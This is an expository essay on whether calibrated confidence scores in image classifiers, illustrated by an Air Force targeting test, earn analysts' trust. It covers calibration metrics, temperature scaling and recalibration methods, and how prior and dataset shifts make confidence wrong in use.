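# Calibrated confidence, trust and decisions by human analysts

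## The claim that calibrated confidence earns trust

Software that labels images, suggests diagnoses or filters messages often gives each answer with a number that stands for the probability that the answer is right. Engineers call these numbers calibrated when they match how often the answers are right, so that nine in ten of the answers marked 90% turn out correct. The claim is that the numbers must be calibrated before human analysts can trust them and act on them, above all where the rules forbid action below a set level of confidence.

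Much of the claim's appeal comes from a US Air Force test. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article for the news site Defense One, Tucker (2021) reported an account of an experimental target-recognition program by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The program was first given data from a sensor that viewed its target at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program's accuracy dropped to "maybe about 25 percent", in Simpson's words, while its confidence in its answers was about 90%. Anyone relying on that confidence figure would have expected about 10 wrong labels in every hundred, when about 75 were wrong.

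The program's confidence worried Simpson more than its accuracy. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the people who had supplied the wrong training data, not the algorithm. He did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for detecting targets.

The story is weak evidence. It consists of round figures from a general's talk, with no count of images, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell which change hurt performance. Retelling has also exaggerated it. Katie Livingstone, in a 2026 report for Air Force Times, writes that the program failed "in real conditions", whereas Tucker describes an experiment. But these weaknesses don't easily explain a gap this large, and the gap is what matters here.

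### From an image to a decision

The Air Force program was a classifier, which means that it took an input and picked one label from a fixed list. Suppose the list is "missile launcher", "truck" and "bare ground". A neural network finishes its work on an image by computing one raw score for each label, say 4, 2 and 1. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

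share of a label = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all labels

Here the shares come to about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier outputs the label with the largest share, "missile launcher", and 0.84 is its posterior confidence: the probability it assigns to its own answer after processing the input. ("Posterior" just means "after the evidence"; "confidence" will do for short.)

Training tunes the raw scores on examples with known answers, so the confidence may be a fair guide to cases that resemble those examples. But the formula does not check the confidence against the record of right and wrong answers. Doubling all three scores raises the confidence to 0.98 without changing the label. A picture of something outside the three classes still yields three shares that add up to 1, and one of them may be large.

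In the Air Force, the person who reads the number is an intelligence analyst, who studies what sensors collect and reports what it means. A radiologist who reads scans is an analyst in the same sense. Menthe, Goldfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Innovation and the Future of Air Force Intelligence Analysis*, found that routine tasks often keep Air Force analysts from doing the larger strategic analyses that the defence strategy calls for. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known effort to automate the work, began in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than people could process it, according to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank SCSP.

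The downstream decision is what somebody does next because of the label. An analyst may point a second sensor at the spot, write the launcher into a report, or pass its coordinates to people who plan strikes. Some downstream steps involve no person, such as when another program takes the label and its confidence as input.

### Trust, reliance and acceptance

Researchers on automation mostly treat trust as an attitude. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. A person can trust a whole system or just its confidence score.

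Warranted trust is trust that the system's actual performance justifies. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives this a causal definition, in which trust is warranted if it comes from the system's real ability to do what the user expects, and unwarranted if it comes from something else, such as an attractive interface. To tell the two apart, the paper suggests measuring how much people trust the system, making the system worse or better, and measuring again. If trust does not change, the system's ability was not the cause.

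Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output in a decision. People over-rely when they follow wrong output and under-rely when they reject correct output. Lee and See mention the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost their benefits.

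Acceptance is a looser term, meaning willingness to use a system at all or to let its output stand. An analyst can accept a tool as part of the job and still dispute many of its labels.

An analyst who thinks a detection tool is poor may still follow its labels if she has ten minutes to clear forty images. She then relies heavily on a tool she does not trust. Whether that reliance does harm depends on how good the tool is on those forty images, which her opinion of it does not determine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, also notes that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly.

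There is some evidence that time pressure makes experts rely more on AI. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology professionals estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. Half the images in each round came with a countdown. The researchers measured how far each person moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average rose modestly, from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it (p = 0.005). The experiment did not ask participants how much they trusted the AI, so it doesn't show whether trust changed too. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students about both trust and reliance. One student called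 AI "terrible at math" but also said that at two in the morning it was the only option. The interviews show that some people rely on AI despite doubting it, but eight students' descriptions of their own habits cannot show how common this is.

Time pressure can also stop people from relying on a system they trust. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. They say trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it.

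Lee and See use "calibration of trust" to mean how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do. This differs from calibrated confidence, which is a property of the numbers a system puts out. A system's confidence could be perfectly calibrated even if nobody trusted the system.

### What Davis claims

Jim Davis, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, links calibrated confidence to analysts' trust in a short paper, *Confident AI* (Davis, 2022). The paper opens with the Air Force test and proposes four principles for systems that deserve confidence: repeatability, believability, sufficiency and adaptability. Davis has ties to the Air Force, where the problem arose. He acknowledges members of the Air Force Research Laboratory as collaborators in the supporting work, and two of the laboratory's researchers co-wrote a related paper with him, *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*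 (Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues, 2022), about identifying the cases that a classifier should decline.

The claim rests on two of the four principles, believability and sufficiency. Under believability, Davis observes that the softmax values of modern neural networks are not usually well calibrated and that engineers can correct them afterwards. He says that well-calibrated confidence improves downstream tasks and "user/analyst acceptance (trust)". Under sufficiency, he says that some mission-critical uses may require a prediction to reach a minimum confidence before anyone acts on it. For predictions that fall short, he describes ways to set the answer aside or make it less specific. Under adaptability, he gives a method for correcting confidence when some classes become more or less common.

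Davis supports the technical parts with equations and earlier experiments on classifiers, but he only asserts the effect on people. He reports no test with analysts or any other users and cites none, and he presents acceptance as an inference, introduced by "therefore". In the same sentence, his parenthesis treats acceptance and trust as one thing, though an analyst can easily have either without the other. The opening example also goes a little beyond its source. Davis writes that the Air Force test left the user with a total lack of confidence in the system, but Tucker does not report what any user felt. The one person Tucker quotes on the test wanted the Air Force to continue with the technology.

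None of this makes the claim wrong, and Jacovi and colleagues give a better argument for it than Davis does. They imagine a model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice, no better than a coin flip. If users learn which kinds of case it tends to get right, they can trust it on those and ignore it on the rest, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. Jacovi and colleagues note that calibrated probabilities are one of the things that can have this effect. On this account, users need a way to tell the system's good answers from its bad ones, and a calibrated confidence score might provide it.

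### Two readings and four premises

"Confidence must be calibrated before analysts can trust it" can be read as a psychological claim that people will not trust a confidence score that doesn't match the tool's past accuracy. A single analyst who trusts an overconfident tool would be a counterexample, even if that trust were foolish.

The claim can also be about warrant. On this reading, analysts may well trust a badly calibrated score, but they would have no good reason to, so their trust doesn't count against the claim. It matters what they trust the system *for*, as Jacovi and colleagues insist. If an analyst trusts the displayed 90% to mean nine in ten, she is trusting the score's calibration, and it is hard to see how her trust could be warranted if the score is badly calibrated. If she trusts the labels to be right, the case is less clear, because a tool with no confidence score might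 earn that trust through a long record on the same kind of image. Davis's "acceptance (trust)" suggests the psychological reading, while his concern with reliable scores for mission-critical action fits the one about warrant, and evidence for either reading does not carry over to the other.

Taken whole, with its promise about action included, the claim needs four premises:

1. Engineers can make confidence match accuracy in the conditions of use.
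2. People can tell when it matches, and trust accordingly.
3. Trust directed in this way improves decisions.
4. A floor on calibrated confidence keeps errors among actions within a known limit.

The last four words of premise 1 matter most. Tucker reports that the Air Force program performed well in perfect conditions. Its confidence may have been reasonable there, but nobody has said whether it was. In the test, the confidence score was badly wrong once the sensor and the view had changed, which is when an analyst would most need an accurate score.

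Premise 2 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because calibration is a property of a set of answers and an analyst sees them one at a time. A single wrong answer marked 90% doesn't show that a tool is miscalibrated, since one in ten such answers should be wrong. Suppose she learns the truth about twenty answers, all marked 90%. A calibrated tool will get four or more wrong about 13% of the time, and an overconfident tool that is right only 80% of the time will get three or fewer wrong about 41% of the time. Twenty cases will therefore often mislead her about which tool she has. She would have detected the Air Force program's overconfidence much sooner, since it would have made about fifteen errors in twenty, but only if somebody told her the truth. It also takes the right kind of experiment to test whether calibration leads her to trust the tool. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists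 only where a person has something to lose, so asking volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure it.

Premise 3 is about results, and an analyst can trust a tool appropriately without getting good results. If she and the tool make the same mistakes, a calibrated confidence score may help her very little. She can also get good results without using any judgment. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone who follows a highly accurate system on every case will do well but still be unable to tell its errors from its successes. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but 20 of these used novices, which is a problem for a claim about analysts.

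Premise 4 depends on the first premise but not on the second or third, since a rule can block action below the confidence floor however anyone feels about the score. Suppose every label in the Air Force test had carried 90% confidence and the rules had set the floor at 80%. Every label would have cleared it, and three in four of the resulting actions would have been mistakes, although an 80% floor would suggest at most one in five. If the program had instead marked each label 25%, their actual accuracy, none would have cleared the floor. The rule would have prevented those mistakes and sent every image back to the analysts.

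## What calibrated confidence is and how it is measured

The first premise, that engineers can make confidence match accuracy, depends on an exact meaning of "match". A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

The vertical bar means "given that", so for c = 0.9 the formula gives nine right answers in ten. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition and states that no real system can meet it perfectly.

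The probability in the formula describes the whole population of cases that the classifier will process, in the proportions in which they arrive. It does not describe a single image, which either shows a launcher or does not. Two classifiers can give the same image 70% and 95% and both be calibrated, because each groups the image with a different set of cases. Since calibration depends on the population, a change in the cases a classifier receives after deployment can make it miscalibrated, even if its software stays the same.

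The formula covers only the top answer, the label the classifier outputs. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from full calibration, which requires that among images given the same set of shares, every class appears as often as its share implies. Suppose a large batch of images all receive 0.6 for "missile launcher", 0.3 for "truck" and 0.1 for "bare ground". If 60% show launchers and the other 40% show bare ground, the top answer is calibrated but the full set of shares is not. An analyst who only wants to know whether a vehicle is present would add 0.6 and 0.3 and expect one in 90% of the images, but only 60% contain one. Under full calibration, the analyst could safely add the shares. Davis wants that property so that a system can fall back on a broader label with higher confidence, though he concedes that it is hard to achieve. He suggests measuring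 it by pooling the shares of all classes, but then shares that are too high for one class can cancel out shares that are too low for another.

### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

To estimate calibration, engineers run the classifier on cases with known answers, sort its answers into groups (or "bins") of similar confidence, and count how many in each group are right. Here is a tool that has given 100 answers at two levels of confidence:

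| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point or bar for each group of answers. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. This tool is overconfident at 0.9, where its accuracy falls below the diagonal, and underconfident at 0.6, where its accuracy is slightly above it. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each group contains, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

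The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It weights each gap by the group's share of all answers and adds the results:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

On average, the tool's confidence differs from its accuracy by 11 percentage points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap, here 15 percentage points.

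The ECE depends on how the engineer groups the answers. If all 100 answers go in one group, their average confidence is 0.78 and their accuracy is 0.71, so the ECE drops to 0.07 although the tool has not changed. This happens because the underconfidence at 0.6 partly cancels the overconfidence at 0.9. Such errors can also cancel completely. If a tool gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.7, and is right 80% of the time on each half, putting them all in one group gives an ECE of zero.

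Narrow groups cause the opposite problem. Real classifiers produce confidences with many decimal places, so a narrow group may contain only a few answers, and chance alone will create a gap between confidence and accuracy. With ten answers per group at 90% confidence, a perfectly calibrated tool will show an average gap of about 0.07. The average gap falls below 0.01 with a thousand answers per group.

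More data reduces the problem for any fixed set of groups but does not eliminate it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a proof that no method can estimate the true ECE with guaranteed accuracy, however many cases are collected, without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence. Accuracy could in principle jump between confidence levels of 0.901 and 0.902, and a finite sample may have no cases at either level.

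A proposed measure needs no groups. To compute it, one sorts the answers by confidence, subtracts each answer's confidence from its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and averages the products. For a calibrated tool, the differences average zero at every level of confidence, and so do the products. If answers at 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, the differences there average −0.15 and the products about 0.0225, the square of the gap. On average the measure never exceeds the true squared error, and it falls far below it only if accuracy swings wildly between neighbouring confidence levels, which seems unlikely for most classifiers. Most published figures are still grouped ECEs, which are hard to interpret without the number of groups and cases.

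### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and a calibrated tool can have low accuracy. If the Air Force program had given every label a confidence of 25%, it would have been calibrated, but only about a quarter of its labels would have been right.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The tool in the table scores about 0.56, because 15 of its 29 wrong answers have the same 0.9 confidence as most of its right ones. Replacing its 0.9 with 0.75 and its 0.6 with 0.65 would reduce the ECE on these 100 answers to zero but leave discrimination at 0.56. A different tool might give every right answer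 0.60 and every wrong one 0.55. It would be badly calibrated, but an analyst who knew this pattern could use its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones without error.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, covers both properties. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², so lower is better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

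Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. (The name is confusing, since a high value is bad.) Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and it is large when the groups really differ. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times one minus itself. For the tool in the table the parts come to

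0.0145 − 0.0024 + 0.2059 = 0.218

Assigning 71%, the tool's overall accuracy, to all 100 answers would score 0.2059, which is better than the tool's own score. Perfect recalibration would lower the tool's score to 0.2035, which is hardly better than assigning 71% to every answer. The tool's main defect is that its two groups of answers are nearly alike in accuracy, and recalibration cannot change that.

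In the limiting case, a forecaster knows only the base rate. Suppose 30% of the images in a collection show a launcher, and he writes "30% chance of a launcher" beside every one. He is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 30% of the images he marked 30% show a launcher. His reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so his Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 consists entirely of uncertainty. His identical forecasts cannot help an analyst decide which image to open first. None of them reaches a 90% floor, whether the question is "launcher" (30%) or "no launcher" (70%), so applying that floor would prevent errors only by preventing all actions.

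In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) ranked 21 classifiers on yes-or-no tasks with tabular data and included this forecaster, which always predicts the class frequencies. It came first on a calibration measure of the ECE type but near the bottom on log-loss, which also penalises poor discrimination. So a low ECE is not enough to let users tell a system's good answers from its bad ones, which is what Jacovi and colleagues had in mind.

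### Errors that cancel in the average

A tool can also be calibrated on average while being underconfident on some kinds of case and overconfident on others. For example, suppose a detector reports 90% confidence in every answer, and is right on 98% of day images and 82% of night images. If it processes equal numbers of each, it is right 90% of the time overall, so its ECE is zero and it exactly meets the definition at the start of this section. But an analyst who sees only the night images will find 18 errors in every hundred answers when she expects ten. A 90% confidence floor would not filter out any of those answers.

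The obvious remedy is to require calibration within each group of cases. If the detector marked day images 98% and night images 82%, both analysts could trust the number as stated, and the night images would fall below the floor. In medicine, *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) asks for calibration plots by age, sex, ethnicity and clinical subtype, because figures for a whole population can hide differences between groups. Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues proposed in 2018, is a stronger version. It requires calibration in every group from a large collection, and the groups may overlap, so the detector would have to be calibrated on night images, on desert images and on desert images at night.

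Calibration cannot be required within every possible group. If the cases are divided finely enough, each group contains one image, whose label is either right or wrong, and only a classifier that was always certain and always right could pass. Well before that point, groups have so little data that a check can mislead an engineer, just as twenty answers can mislead an analyst. Kelly acknowledges that some patient groups will be too small to analyse, and that many of these measures have no accepted threshold for failure. Somebody therefore has to choose which groups matter for the job, and a tool that passes may still be miscalibrated on a group that nobody checked.

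### Calibration for the decision at hand

*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called cutoff calibration error, which is based on how people use confidence to make decisions. In the paper's example, a doctor rarely needs to distinguish a 73% risk from a 74% risk, but she needs to know whether a patient's risk is above the 80% that calls for immediate attention. For any range of confidence, such as 0.9 and above, one adds the gaps between confidence and outcome, letting positive and negative gaps cancel, and divides by the number of all answers. The cutoff calibration error is the largest result for any range, ignoring its sign. For the tool in the table, the answers at 0.9 give 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, those at 0.6 give 0.02 in the other direction, and both together give 0.07, so the error is 0.09.

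Unlike the true ECE, the cutoff calibration error can be estimated reliably from ordinary amounts of data. It also limits the extra loss from acting whenever the stated confidence reaches a threshold. Rossellini and colleagues compare a person who follows this rule with one who uses the best rule under which higher confidence never counts against acting. If the loss from a wrong decision is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the first person's average loss exceeds the second's by at most twice the cutoff calibration error.

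Being close to calibrated in a looser sense gives no such protection. One of their examples, adapted here to rain, involves a place where it rains on three days in four. A forecaster says 74.9% before every wet day and 75.1% before every dry one. Each forecast is a tenth of a percentage point from 75%, which would be perfectly calibrated if he gave it every day. Yet anyone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is 75% or more will be wrong every day.

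For the same reason, a tool with a low overall ECE can still be badly calibrated on the few answers near a high floor. The average gap between confidence and accuracy in a range of answers can be as large as the overall ECE divided by that range's share of all answers. Suppose a tool has an ECE of 0.02, and 400 of its 10,000 answers clear a 95% floor, with an average confidence of 97%. Those answers are 4% of the total, so their gap could be as large as 0.02 ÷ 0.04 = 0.5. They might be right only 47% of the time, which would mean 212 errors where an analyst expected 12. A real tool may do much better than this worst case, but an analyst can rule it out only by counting the errors among the answers above the floor.

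### Repair by temperature scaling

Engineers usually correct miscalibration after training, and the best-known method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularized. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and measured an ECE of 16.53% using 15 confidence groups. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.26%.

The method works as follows:

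1. Freeze the trained network and run it on a calibration set, labelled cases that it did not see in training.
2. Divide all the raw scores by one positive number T, the temperature, before softmax turns them into shares.
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest average log-loss on the calibration set.
4. Use that same T for every new case.

With a temperature of 2, the scores 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "missile launcher" drops from 0.84 to 0.63. Temperatures below 1 raise confidence. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigned to the true label. If that probability was 0.98, the loss is 0.02, and if it was 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore add a lot to the loss, so a classifier that makes many of them will get a high temperature.

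*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that there is a single best T as long as the calibration set contains at least one misclassified case. At that temperature, the average loss implied by the classifier's own shares equals the average loss the engineer observes. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the repair pushes every confidence towards 100%. With a small calibration set, the lack of mistakes may be luck, and the repair then creates overconfidence instead of reducing it. Mattei and Loureiro mention forbidding temperatures below 1 as a simple safeguard.

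Dividing an image's scores by a positive temperature does not change their order, so the label and the accuracy stay the same and only the confidence changes. With more than two classes, however, this can change how images rank by confidence. For example, an image with shares of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 starts above one with 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01, but at a temperature of 2 their top shares become 0.46 and 0.51, so the second image ranks higher. This matters if analysts work through a queue in order of confidence.

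A single temperature also cannot fix overconfidence in one condition and underconfidence in another when the two cancel out. On the mixed images, the day-and-night detector's 90% confidence already matches its accuracy, so the method has nothing to correct. Engineers would need a separate temperature for each condition. Davis similarly recommends a separate temperature for each label the classifier can output, since a tool can be overconfident about launchers and underconfident about trucks.

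Guo and colleagues concluded that modern networks were poorly calibrated, but their networks date from 2017 and earlier. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated. Whether a new classifier is overconfident should therefore be measured rather than assumed.

### Which repairs recent tests support

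Temperature scaling is no longer clearly the best calibration method. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and ranked them by how much each improved the Brier score. They didn't rank by ECE because a method can achieve almost perfect calibration by replacing every output with the base rate, which makes the classifier useless. A method that adjusts only the output can't add information, so any improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration.

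Structured matrix scaling performed best on image tasks with several classes. It adjusts each class's score using the scores of all the others, with penalties that keep it from fitting the quirks of a small calibration set. On a typical task it beat about 95% of the competing methods, while the unrepaired classifier beat fewer than 20%. The penalties seem to be essential, since plain matrix scaling has about as many adjustable numbers and raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49% in the 2017 experiments. Temperature scaling finished outside the top five on average. These results should be treated with caution because the four people who built the benchmark also invented structured matrix scaling, though they have published their data and code so others can check the result. Their ranking is for full calibration, and they note that it might differ for the top answer alone, which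 is often what an analyst sees.

For yes-or-no tasks the evidence is more mixed. Berta and colleagues rank quadratic scaling (also their own), Platt scaling and beta calibration highest. All three fit a smooth curve from old confidence to new. Manokhin and Grønhaug tested five methods and also favour beta calibration, which improved log-loss in 67% of their comparisons. They also recommend Venn–Abers prediction, which is related to isotonic regression, a method that fits a rising staircase of confidence levels. But in their tests Platt scaling helped only half the time, and in *CalArena* Venn–Abers barely improved on the uncorrected classifier for tabular data. Part of the disagreement may come from how the methods are applied, because Berta and colleagues found that Platt scaling does much worse when engineers apply it to probabilities instead of their logarithms.

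Both studies found that recalibrating a classifier sometimes does harm. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that the strongest tabular classifiers seldom improved and sometimes got worse, though part of the loss may have come from setting aside training data for calibration. In the largest set of yes-or-no tasks in *CalArena*, no method consistently beat leaving the classifier unchanged.

Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the observed frequency in its group, did poorly in *CalArena*. It tends to score well on ECE but worsen the Brier score. It is nonetheless used, for example in a tool that predicts death after a heart attack. *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reports that tool's calibration by ECE. About 3% of the patients in the study's Korean registry died in hospital,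 so a forecast of 3% for every patient would also have had an ECE close to zero. The tool does discriminate well, but the evidence for this comes from other measures.

The first premise therefore has good support for an image classifier like the Air Force's, provided, as Guo and colleagues state, that the training, calibration and test cases all come from the same source. A temperature fitted to slanted views of a single missile may not produce calibrated confidence for several missiles seen from overhead.

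## How a calibrated score becomes wrong in use

A score that matched accuracy when engineers checked it can stop matching once analysts use it. The easiest cause to correct is a change in how common each class is.

### When targets become rarer

Suppose engineers calibrate a launcher detector on a collection in which half the images show a launcher. An analyst then runs it over a region where only one image in ten does. Launchers look as they did before, and so does everything else, but the detector's 90% is now far too high. Bayes' rule gives the size of the error:

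odds after seeing the image = odds before × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often launchers receive a given score than other things do. In the calibration images, the odds of a launcher were 1 to 1 before scoring. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 afterwards, so the likelihood ratio is 9. This ratio depends on what launchers look like, not on how common they are, so it still holds in the new region. The odds there are 1 to 9 before scoring and 9 × 1/9 = 1 afterwards, so the chance of a launcher is 50%. Where 1% of images show a launcher, the odds after scoring are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, and the chance is about 8%.

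| Score learned on half-and-half data | Likelihood ratio | Real chance where 10% are targets | Real chance where 1% are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 92% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 99% | 91% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives an equally simple rule for any number of classes. The rule multiplies each class's share by its new frequency, divides by its old frequency, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The earlier image had shares of 0.84 for "missile launcher", 0.11 for "truck" and 0.04 for "bare ground". If the three classes were equally common in training, then in a region with 1% launchers, 19% trucks and 80% bare ground, the shares become 0.13, 0.34 and 0.53. The label changes to "bare ground", whereas temperature scaling never changes the label.

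*Posterior Adaptation With New Priors* (Davis, 2020) describes the method that Davis recommends under adaptability. He treats the likelihoods (how probable the image is under each class) as unknowns and writes out Bayes' rule once for each class, which gives a set of linear equations. He proves that they have exactly one positive solution, apart from an overall scale that cancels later. He finds it as an eigenvector of a matrix, then puts the recovered likelihoods back into Bayes' rule with the new frequencies. Solving the equations by hand shows that each likelihood is proportional to the old share divided by the old frequency, so the method gives the same result as the simple rule.

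Davis tested the correction on artificial data from two overlapping bell curves. When the classes went from equally common to 80% and 20%, the correction cut the error rate from 15.9% to 11.2%. Errors on the common class fell from 1,269 to 362 in 8,000, but errors on the rare class rose from 319 to 756 in 2,000. If the rare class were launchers, the corrected classifier would miss 38% of them instead of 16%. That tradeoff is right only if both kinds of error are equally bad. An analyst who considers a missed launcher worse than a false alarm should still use the corrected probabilities, but with a lower threshold for acting.

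All of this requires knowing the new frequencies. In *Confident AI*, Davis leaves the task of finding them to a "monitoring procedure", using the example of a robot that moves between indoor and outdoor settings. The robot's designers can count the objects in each setting beforehand, but an analyst searching a region for launchers often doesn't know how many there are and may be searching to find out.

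The analyst can sometimes estimate how common launchers are from the detector's output. Suppose the detector flags 90% of images that show launchers and 10% of those that don't, and it flags 18% of the new images. The share of new images that show launchers is then (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 10%. When launchers are rare, a small change in the false-alarm rate can make this estimate badly wrong. If 1% of images show launchers and the false-alarm rate has risen from 10% to 11%, the same calculation gives 2.2%.

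Another remedy is to leave the frequency out of the score. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends that systems output likelihood ratios when the frequencies in use may differ from those in training. Programs that verify identity by voice commonly do this. The user must then supply a frequency herself, so she knows which one is being assumed.

### When the inputs change

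The Bayes correction assumes that launchers look as they did in training. A new sensor, a new viewing angle or, in medicine, another hospital's scanner can break that kind of assumption, and engineers cannot detect the error from the training data. If all the training images were taken at a slant, launchers seen from overhead might still resemble the launchers in those images, or they might resemble trucks. In either case, engineers would build the same classifier, fit the same temperature and measure the same low ECE. The classifier would also give any particular overhead image the same label and confidence, but its accuracy on overhead images would differ between the two cases. The engineers would need labelled overhead images to find out which case applied.

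An adversary is even harder to deal with because he chooses the inputs. Once he finds a camouflage pattern that makes the classifier label a launcher "truck" with 95% confidence, he can paint it on every launcher. The fraction of "truck" labels at 95% confidence that are correct then depends on how many painted launchers he deploys.

Tests on satellite images show how large the loss can be. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) took 16 image networks, trained a simple classifier on top of each for four labelling tasks, and degraded the test images with synthetic cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. On clean images the classifiers were right 84% of the time, with an average ECE below 0.04. Under medium cloud their accuracy fell to 34%, and all but one of the 16 had an ECE above 0.2. Under the heaviest cloud accuracy was 15% and the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Motion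 blur did less harm, and accuracy was still 66% at medium strength. Accuracy is bound to fall under complete cloud cover, but confidence should have fallen with it, and almost all of the classifiers became overconfident instead.

Specialised networks, trained on satellite or aerial images, became more overconfident than networks trained on ordinary photographs. In the two tasks where every network received the same colour images, medium cloud raised the average ECE to 0.44 for the specialised networks and 0.25 for the others, though the two groups had been level on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this happens because the specialised networks' internal representation of an image changes less when the image gets worse. Their confidence therefore changes less too, even though they lose just as much of the information they need. The evidence is correlational, and they present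 this explanation as a hypothesis.

An engineer cannot avoid the problem by picking whichever network is best calibrated on clean images. The 16 networks' ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under medium cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). *MVC-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for calibration methods on medical images. For most of the models tested on eye scans, a method's rank on familiar data did not predict its rank on data from elsewhere.

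Temperature scaling did not repair the satellite classifiers' calibration either. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, as engineers would have to do before deployment. A classifier based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Synthetic cloud only approximates real change. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, most of which involved real changes of scanner, tissue stain, population or place. Classifiers built on large pretrained networks were better calibrated after the change than classifiers trained from scratch. Calibration also improved when they averaged the outputs of three models or, for single models, added unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set, about one for every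 ten ordinary images.

The texture photographs often made calibration worse on familiar data. With temperature scaling, this happens because a temperature high enough to restrain confidence on unfamiliar images also lowers it on familiar ones. The two studies averaged different kinds of models, which may explain why they seem to disagree about averaging. Lehmann and colleagues averaged five satellite classifiers that were built on the same network and so shared its blind spots, and this did not solve the problem. Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained models.

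### What monitoring can detect without labels

Without true labels, a monitoring program can still detect that images have become darker, that the classifier outputs "truck" twice as often as before, or that average confidence has fallen. But a fall in average confidence is an unreliable warning sign. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) describes a network that predicts from camera images whether a machine will stay safe. In the dark, the network's discrimination between safe and unsafe cases fell from 0.944 to 0.676, yet scores derived from its own output separated altered images from normal ones with a discrimination of at most 0.543, barely better than chance. Separate measures of how unusual the images were gave better-calibrated confidence.

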